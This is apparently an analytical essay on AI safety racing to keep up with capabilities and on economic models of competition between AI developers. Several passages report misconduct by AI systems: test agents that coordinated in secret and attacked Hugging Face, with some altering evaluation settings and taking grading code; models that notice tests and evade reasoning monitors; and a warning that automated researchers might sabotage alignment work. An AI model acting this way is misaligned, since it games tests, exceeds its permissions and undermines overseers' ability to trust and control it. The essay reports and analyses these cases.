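The following numbers are invented to show how these limits combine. Suppose a dangerous new capability takes 18 months of research. Making it safe takes 12 months of research, then 6 months of institutional work that AI cannot speed up, such as passing a rule and training inspectors. At today's pace, both take 18 months. If AI triples the speed of all research, the capability takes 18/3 = 6 months and making it safe takes 12/3 + 6 = 10 months.

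| Speed of research | Capability | Safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 months | 18 months | none |
| Twice as fast | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Three times | 6 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| Ten times | 1.8 months | 7.2 months | 5.4 months |

Safety falls behind here even though nobody is racing and AI helps both kinds of research equally. At triple speed, more help for safety researchers could not fully close the gap, because the institutional work that follows their research would take as long as the capability. Starting the institutional work on the first day would close the gap, because researchers would finish in four months and institutions in six, just in time. This is only partly realistic, because although a government can hire inspectors before anyone knows what they should inspect, it cannot approve a safeguard before someone invents it.

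The developer could also wait four months before releasing the model, or before building it if it would be dangerous even in the laboratory. Without rivals, waiting would cost the developer four months of revenue.

### What extra time would buy

Amodei thinks slowing down would have helped little in 2023 but would help a lot now, because alignment researchers only recently got models worth studying.

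One objection is that extra time can be used for more than alignment research. Governments could have spent a pause in 2023 recruiting experts, training auditors and helping hospitals secure their computers, none of which required a model capable of deception. In the illustration, every month of institutional work finished early makes safety ready a month sooner. Anthropic has accepted part of this point. According to The Decoder, it wants the world to have the option of slowing down so that "societal structures" as well as alignment research can keep up.

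Amodei's essay on policy contains a partial answer. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork while missing the worst risks. Most policymakers also saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology and were hard to persuade that it needed more than light regulation. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and waited for better evidence before asking for stricter laws.

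This is a good argument against writing detailed rules too early. It is a much weaker argument against building general capacity, since a government that employs people who understand AI can write better rules whenever the evidence arrives. But the objection holds only if governments would have used the time, and politicians who saw no danger in 2023 might have spent a pause doing nothing. Time gained by slowing down now could be wasted in the same way. Amodei is probably right that a year would help alignment researchers more now than in 2023, and it would help even more if institutions had been ready for it.

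### AI as a safety researcher

If AI can speed up research, it can speed up safety research, and may even help it more than capability research. IT之家 reports Anthropic's observation that safety work usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. In Cotra's formula, ten times the labour with the same computing power makes progress about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). If labour counted for more in safety research, with an exponent of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing power, the same increase would make progress about 6.3 times as fast. The exponent of 0.8 is only an example, but it shows that automation need not make safety research fall behind.

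AI is also getting better at deciding what to try next, which matters in open-ended research. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

But the same labour can also work on capability, and a company decides how to divide it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capability and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Computing power would have been an imperfect measure of how Anthropic divided its efforts, because safety work needs less of it, but outsiders have little other evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper that proposes better measures, concludes that existing data may not show whether automation speeds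 up capabilities more than safety.

People also have to check what the AI produces. An automated safety researcher could make honest mistakes, and a companion post to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that a misaligned one might sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of its successors. Human attention is already scarce. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work for closer inspection each week, passes the 50 or so most urgent to people, and leaves the rest to automated systems. This may be a sensible use of human time, but it makes the safety of one AI system depend on the reliability of another.

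Checking is easiest where a computer can do it with certainty. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. A program verifies every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude. People had needed 20 years of combined work to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. Claude's work is real progress, and it strengthens the sort of software that attackers would target.

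The proofs are still narrow in scope. One set covers only single-threaded test programs and inputs up to a certain size. A proof of the wrong property is also useless, even if a computer has checked it. Specifying the right property is harder in alignment, because nobody knows how to state "this model will not deceive its overseers" precisely enough for a computer to verify. AI can therefore relieve the bottleneck in software security well before it relieves the one in alignment.

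### How safety work fared in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying more to find out how OpenAI was scoring them than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

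Amodei was struck that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast, but the incident itself shows that one of the best-resourced developers failed to contain agents it had deliberately set to practise hacking, an experiment that clearly called for tight isolation.

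The aftermath is more encouraging. METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, they found several, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes. Outsiders could find these weaknesses and engineers could fix them because the first serious failure was survivable.

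A second bad sign is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs of this than before, and in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe. More capable models will probably be better at noticing, so developers may have to improve their tests just to learn as much as they used to.

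Measures of danger can also lag, and a warning is of little use if it comes after the event or if people can't agree on when it was due. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

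Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, gives mixed evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was moving from trying to fully explain neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The change is a sensible response to a deadline, but it means that developers may have to build far more capable models without understanding how they work.

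These cases suggest that safety work goes fastest where faults leave visible traces or a computer can check the result, and slowest where a capable model might be hiding something. They aren't enough to calculate how far safety is behind capability.

### The adaptation buffer

For misuse, society may get some extra time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes that the first model with a dangerous skill is usually very expensive to build, but the cost of copying it then drops quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an *adaptation buffer*. During it, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

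Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping their best models private for a while. Researchers can also forecast capabilities more precisely, so that preparation begins before the first model arrives. She opposes trying to keep a capability from everyone forever, because enforcement would have to become increasingly invasive as ordinary computers became able to run it.

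Epoch's table gives a rough idea of how long the buffer lasts. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download, scored 151 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first model to reach that score. Moonshot's previous Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind OpenAI's o3. These are overall scores, and models with the same score can differ greatly in hacking ability.

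Anthropic put the idea into practice with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security holes. In spring 2026 the company withheld it from the public and first gave it to selected organisations that could use it to repair important software. Amodei writes that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and made the risks of AI undeniable to many policymakers. The buffer worked as Toner intended for the companies that got the model early, because they could search their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

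Restricted release did less for institutions that are slow to install software fixes. If downloadable models follow after five to seven months, they would have reached Mythos-level hacking ability between about September and November 2026. A software company can fix a vulnerability in days, but a hospital isn't protected until it installs the fix, which may take much longer than half a year. Restricted release helps the slowest institutions only if someone helps them during those months.

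Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail if AI progresses so fast that several new threats arrive at once. She also does not offer it as an answer to loss of control, where the danger can begin inside the developer's own laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so delaying the model's release would not have prevented the attack.

The length of the buffer also depends on whether all the leading developers hold back. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because it owned the model, but a rival with an equally good model could have started selling its own the next day.

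## Why rivals take fewer precautions and move faster

A developer that holds back an AI model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Several researchers have built formal models of how much precaution rivals would give up, and how much faster they would go, to avoid such a loss. Researchers can use these models to find out which assumptions lead to a dangerous race, but not to forecast what OpenAI or Google DeepMind will do, because the models reduce companies to a few numbers.

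### Winning by taking less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

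The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If capabilities range up to 10, that point rarely changes who wins. If they range only up to 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes them in full.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

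Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. This sounds strange, but Armstrong and his co-authors thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is better than losing by *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*es*/*μ*. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which costs ε/*n*. The team has no reason to change its mind when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

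*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. A stronger team can afford more care. Balancing gain and cost as before gives *e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which precaution rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/*k*, with *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, again up to a maximum of 1. Since all teams follow the same rule, the most capable one wins. The best of *n* random capabilities averages *μn*/(*n* + 1), so the probability of disaster is

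1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)*k*)

when *μ* is less than *k*, and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. When the leader takes precaution *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ, and so can't gain more than *s* − Δ by winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader takes that much care and no more. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is

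1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ),

without the last term if *μ* is less than *e*.

With *μ* = 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

This leaves everyone worse off. In the top row, two teams that know nothing each expect a payoff of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and would expect 0.5. But neither team can raise its expected payoff to 0.5 by taking full precautions alone.

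### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capability. In the two-team race at full enmity, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a precaution level of *s* = 0.75. Once they know their own capability, only a team at the very top of the range is still that careful. Weaker teams compensate for their lack of skill by taking less care, and the winner's precaution level averages only 0.5.

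When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If the two teams are 0.1 apart in capability, the leader can take a precaution of only 0.1 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If they are at least 1 apart, the leader can be perfectly safe.

Making capabilities public does the most harm when skill matters a lot. At *μ* = 5, with two teams at full enmity, the probability of disaster is 0% if teams know nobody's capability, 5% if each knows only its own, and 19% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only when it is weak, so the winner can be reckless only if every team is weak, which is rare. When capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks if they are close to level.

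AI companies are probably closer to the public case now than researchers were in 2013, because benchmarks rank their released models. But the model is weak grounds for keeping progress secret, because its result about publicity depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the winner depends partly on luck. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning, whatever the lead. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%.

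They find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead is more likely to win, because cutting a corner is then more likely to change the winner. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. Below that, states that discover they are evenly matched have less reason to cut corners, while states that discover they are far apart still relax. Knowing nothing is never riskier than private knowledge. The right advice therefore depends on how decisive a small lead is in AI, which nobody has measured.

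Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In one, Soviet leaders encouraged belief in a missile gap in 1957 by exaggerating their missile production. The United States could not see the real numbers, and by 1961 the Soviets had only 4 intercontinental missiles to America's 40. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was visible to everyone and set off a close race in space, with the first American satellite following four months later. These examples fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because the Soviet boast and the Sputnik launch both date from October 1957, and it is hard to say which one Washington was reacting to.

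The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care and is tempted to rely on the other's. This is closer to the situation in AI, where OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test even though OpenAI had not won the race.

A close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states with a risky technology, when rivals are moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use the technology until it has caught up, roughly as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. Between bitter enemies, though, a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper.

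The least realistic assumption may be that each team chooses its precautions once. Real developers can change them when they see what rivals do, as firms can in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

### How much faster a race goes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how careful to be, but it does not include time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how fast developers choose to move. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

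Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed it uses 45% for customers, 50% for capability and 5% for safety. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research doubles the pace of progress, and AI at the end of the period makes research ten times as fast as at the beginning. Because computing power keeps growing, halving the capability share from 50% to 25% only stretches the period from 18 months to 22.

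Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge *S*, which lowers the hazard rate:

hazard rate = (danger from models in use + danger from training stronger ones) × exp(−*S*).

A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard rate to about 36% of its previous level. A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, which lowers the risk, but also spends more time there, which raises it. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge matters more. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

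Besides ordinary impatience for profits, developers have two reasons to hurry. First, they are competing for a commercial prize that makes up half of all the value at stake. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by about 2.5. If three developers are level, each has a one-third chance of winning, but a one-year lead over both rivals raises that chance to 55%. Second, each of the three counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which is called the hazard externality.

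Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. The delay reduces a racing developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from impatience and 2.5% from a lower chance of winning the prize. Since the developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, it waits only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, all developers arrive together and count all of the danger, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, which is one thirty-third of what a racing developer requires.

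For *N* developers, the racing bar is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly rate of impatience, *κ* is the strength of the link between arriving early and winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the total value. Under a common rule it is just *r*. Three developers would then behave as follows:

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
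|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than findings. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how long a real race would last or how likely it is to end in catastrophe. It can only show how the same developers would behave under other incentives if a real race matched these assumptions.

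The common rule in the table is also close to a halt. Developers that put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research finish only because their total computing power keeps doubling, reaching about 2,900 times its initial level by month 69. Investors would be unlikely to pay for so many chips if the companies buying them had almost stopped improving their products. Gan lists the assumption that computing power grows by itself as one of the model's limits. A milder common rule, allowed to delay arrival by at most 12 months, lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 47%.

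### The contest or the externality

The two incentives call for different remedies, so it matters which one does more to speed up the race. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would reduce the externality, but they would still compete for the prize.

In Gan's baseline, a common rule would cut the 75% probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that reduction depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves 39% for the contest. The two shares average 65%. The order matters this much because the incentives reinforce each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains by speed, including the prize.

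If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the corresponding shares are 69%, 20% and 44%. On average, the externality then explains more than the contest, so the contest is clearly the main cause only for people who think a race is extremely dangerous.

Gan's calibration fails if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes developers settle on the assumed 50%. Each month is so dangerous that getting through the takeoff faster considerably reduces exposure. Such a short takeoff is a realistic possibility, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength instead of recalibrating it, developers facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their computing power into capability research and the remaining 5% into safety.

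The calibration also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the externality alone would then make developers race harder than Gan assumes, even with no prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though these figures are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general. Someone who still accepts them as the full-speed risk doesn't need the contest to explain why developers hurry.

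Two more failures concern the nature of the danger. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause for safety work at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. No contest would fit if the risk stayed above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger came from using powerful models rather than from training stronger ones.

### The number of competitors

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five usually makes the race much more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak and therefore reckless.

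Gan's results show the same pattern as the usual case. Two developers would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and take 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put in the maximum of 95% and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance. Each additional developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and reduces the share of the total danger that each counts as its own.

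These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If every developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may race less hard as the field grows, since it always takes into account the same fraction of the danger it creates. Total danger still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, up to five developers, because more developers are adding to it.

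*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. Gan gives every new developer its own computing power, while this paper divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. It finds that as the number of firms grows, a larger share of the pool goes into speed instead of safety. The agreement is reassuring because a new start-up probably both attracts new investment and hires researchers away from its rivals.

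They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Firms do this because "other firms are racing", as Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A firm that stayed out would still suffer if a catastrophe occurred.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. A firm without rivals would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 from building AGI, so it would not build it. If a rival is going ahead regardless, a firm that stays out expects −0.4 × 200 = −80. A firm that joins the race has an even chance of winning, so it expects 0.6 × 50 − 80 = −50. Even if joining raised the chance of catastrophe to 45%, the firm would expect −62.5, which is still better than staying out.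 So both firms race and lose 50 on average, although they would lose nothing if neither raced.

This could explain how a company head can sincerely warn of catastrophe and still build as fast as possible. Such a person would also have good reason to want a law that slows everyone. But someone aiming for regulatory capture would behave the same way, so we can't tell from a developer's warnings alone whether they are sincere.

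According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, AGI always arrives sooner when firms have more resources. If there are few firms and AGI is worth having, more resources can also make AGI safer, because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make AGI less safe.

None of this shows that a single developer would be best. All three models leave out the risk that the winner would abuse its power, which was Altman and Brockman's reason for valuing competition.

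### Open publication and restraint by one developer

In Gan's model, developers would voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all published their capability discoveries immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would move everyone forward along the same path, and each developer would have to weigh all the resulting danger against its own impatience.

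This is an idealised kind of open source, and actual releases fall well short of it. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and if it never publishes some of its research, it again has a private reason to hurry. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same publications, and misuse, since loss of control is the only catastrophe in the model. Publishing everything about an AI system that can design pathogens might be too dangerous even if it slowed the race.

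Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three developers slows to the common-rule pace by itself, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 points, from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. That would be well worth having if the numbers were right, but the developer that slowed would give up much of its chance of winning the prize, while its rivals would get most of the benefit.

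### Whether safety has to cost speed

In all these models, more safety means less speed, or at least fewer resources for moving fast. Many precautions do take time, such as another month of tests, but others improve the product. A company that wants an AI agent to handle its accounts needs one that follows instructions and doesn't make things up, so work on reliability can bring in customers.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the usual incentives for companies not to rush or neglect safety are weaker for AI than for other products. Customers normally pay more for safe products, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts can make it pay for harm. Entering a market later can also be an advantage, because a company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes and knows better what regulators will want. Drug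 companies gain by reaching the market early, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

Competition can even increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that buy access to an AI model from one provider and use it in competing products. Travel agencies, for example, might use it to answer questions about cancelled bookings. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation. An agency that trains its chatbot more carefully has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers take the prize from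 one another by moving faster.

The provider has weaker incentives because its safety work benefits all the firms downstream, but it can't collect the full value in fees. It may therefore spend too little on safety, which is discouraging because the providers are the frontier developers. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophes and covers only frequent, less harmful errors, which companies can reduce by collecting more data.

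Some technical evidence suggests that safety training need not make a model much less capable. Researchers call the loss of ability the *alignment tax*. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a training method that reduced the performance of two small open models by less than 1% on most general tests, and by 2.67% at worst. Most other methods the researchers tried did much more damage to mathematical and programming ability, so better techniques can lower the tax. But these tests don't measure the time a developer might spend checking that a new model is safe to release, which could be months.

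The market argument is weakest for the most serious dangers. Customers can tell when a chatbot gets their bookings wrong, but not whether it would deceive its makers in some rare situation, and even the makers may not know. Many victims are not customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people whose likeness someone has used in fake intimate images. A company also can't lose more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, harming more people doesn't add to its losses.

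Armstrong and colleagues' model subtracts one point from a team's score for each unit of precaution. Suppose it subtracts *a* points instead, so that the score is *c* − *as*. Dividing every score by *a* does not change who wins, and it turns the race into the original one with capabilities up to *μ*/*a* instead of *μ*. Halving *a* thus has the same effect as doubling *μ*. For two teams at full enmity, it lowers the probability of disaster from 25%, 50% and 52% to 0%, 15% and 30%. If precautions raised the score, every team would take all of them. Real developers presumably already take the precautions that help them compete, so the race concerns only the rest.

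In Gan's model the benefit is smaller, because developers use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every developer used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, each would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be 4.1%. Developers would also speed up if safety research became 25% more productive, so the risk would fall to 66%, instead of the 63% expected at their old speed. The White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, could therefore lower the risk in this model without slowing the race.

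Customers could slow the race if they stopped rewarding the first developer to arrive. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the link between arriving early and winning the prize cuts research to 8% of computing power, lengthens the takeoff to 29 months and lowers the risk to 49%. Doubling it raises research to the 95% maximum and the risk to 81%. Much of the danger in the model depends on how long a lead in AI lasts.

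An article in Lawfare argues that the advantage of releasing first does not last long. Rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer new AI, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep users on a leading social network. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may even prefer to wait for a rival's release to reveal whether the technology is safe. This can make firms wait longer than would be best for their joint profits. The result depends on the model's assumption that firms can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm.

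Choi and colleagues also give reasons a lead might last. Users produce data that improve the leader's next model, and switching is inconvenient once an AI agent has learned their habits. The leader can also use its best unreleased model to build the next one. Rivals can't copy that advantage from a public release, and it grows as AI does more of the research.

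## When competitors slow down by their own choice

AI companies watch one another for years and can change speed in any month, so if one slows down, another may too. In some economists' models, the race still ends in disaster, while in others two companies that care only about profit slow down without any law forcing them to.

### Racing, pacing or either

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year at half speed adds as much as six months at full speed. The capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold is the highest capability that existing safety knowledge and institutions can handle, and it can be above or below the frontier. It rises at a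 steady rate *g*, slower than full speed.

There is no danger until the frontier passes the threshold. After that, both firms face a hazard rate *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when both advance.

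In the simplest case, *λ* is the same however far the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace themselves at speed *g*, they stay safe and their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*). If both race, their profits grow at the full rate *α* − *β*, but disaster may end them at any time. For a firm that discounts future profits at a rate *r*, the two courses are worth

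pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If *α* − *β* is 0.04 a month and *g* is 0.5, profits grow by 4% a month in a race and 2% a month with pacing, so the firms prefer pacing once the hazard reaches 2% a month. That is a high risk to tolerate, equivalent to a 21% chance of disaster within a year.

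This inequality compares two futures in which both firms behave the same way. It does not show that either future is an equilibrium, since one firm might gain by behaving differently from the other. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for equilibrium. The lower one is the same as in the inequality, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because a firm that races is sure of at least the racing value whatever its rival does. Below this cutoff, no promise to pace can last.

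The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*. Imagine a leader at the threshold whose rival never slows down. If the leader paces for a short while, it avoids the hazard during that time but gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth. It doesn't get the *β* part back, because the rival keeps advancing. When the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down anyway, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. With invented values of 0.10 for *α* and 0.06 for *β*, the three regions are:

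| Hazard rate above the threshold | Chance of disaster within a year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a month | Below 21% | Racing only |
| 2% to 5% a month | 21% to 45% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a month | Above 45% | Pacing only |

In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. A firm gains nothing by racing if its rival would immediately race too. People who favour racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which racing is best whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that assumption partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

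When safety progress is faster, developers give up less by showing restraint. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 2% to 0.8% a month and from 5% to 2% a month.

### Leads, late starts and hidden models

When one firm is ahead, pacing means that the leader slows down or stops, the follower races until it catches up, and then both advance with the threshold. The leader gives up its lead because only the frontier creates danger in this model, so a rival that is catching up harms only the leader's profits. But the leader will wait only if it expects the rival to slow down once they are level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival that then keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A firm that cares only about profit will avoid even this small loss.

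Restraint also becomes harder to achieve if the firms put it off. Once the frontier is above the threshold, existing models stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With the values above, including a discount rate of 5% a month and a hazard of 3% a month, two firms that are level will pause together only if safety needs less than about 6.4 months to catch up. Otherwise, they prefer to keep racing. At a hazard of 6% a month, they would pause for up to 14 months.

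The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the new model. A firm that secretly races through a lag of *L* months gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and keeps it even if the rival then starts racing too.

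Pacing can survive a short lag but not always a long one. With the same values, the longest lag it can survive is 5.6 months at a hazard of 2.5% a month, 11.8 months at 3% and 29 months at 4%. Above 5%, it can survive a lag of any length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside each company could in effect shorten the lag by revealing progress before release.

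### Waiting for the other to stop

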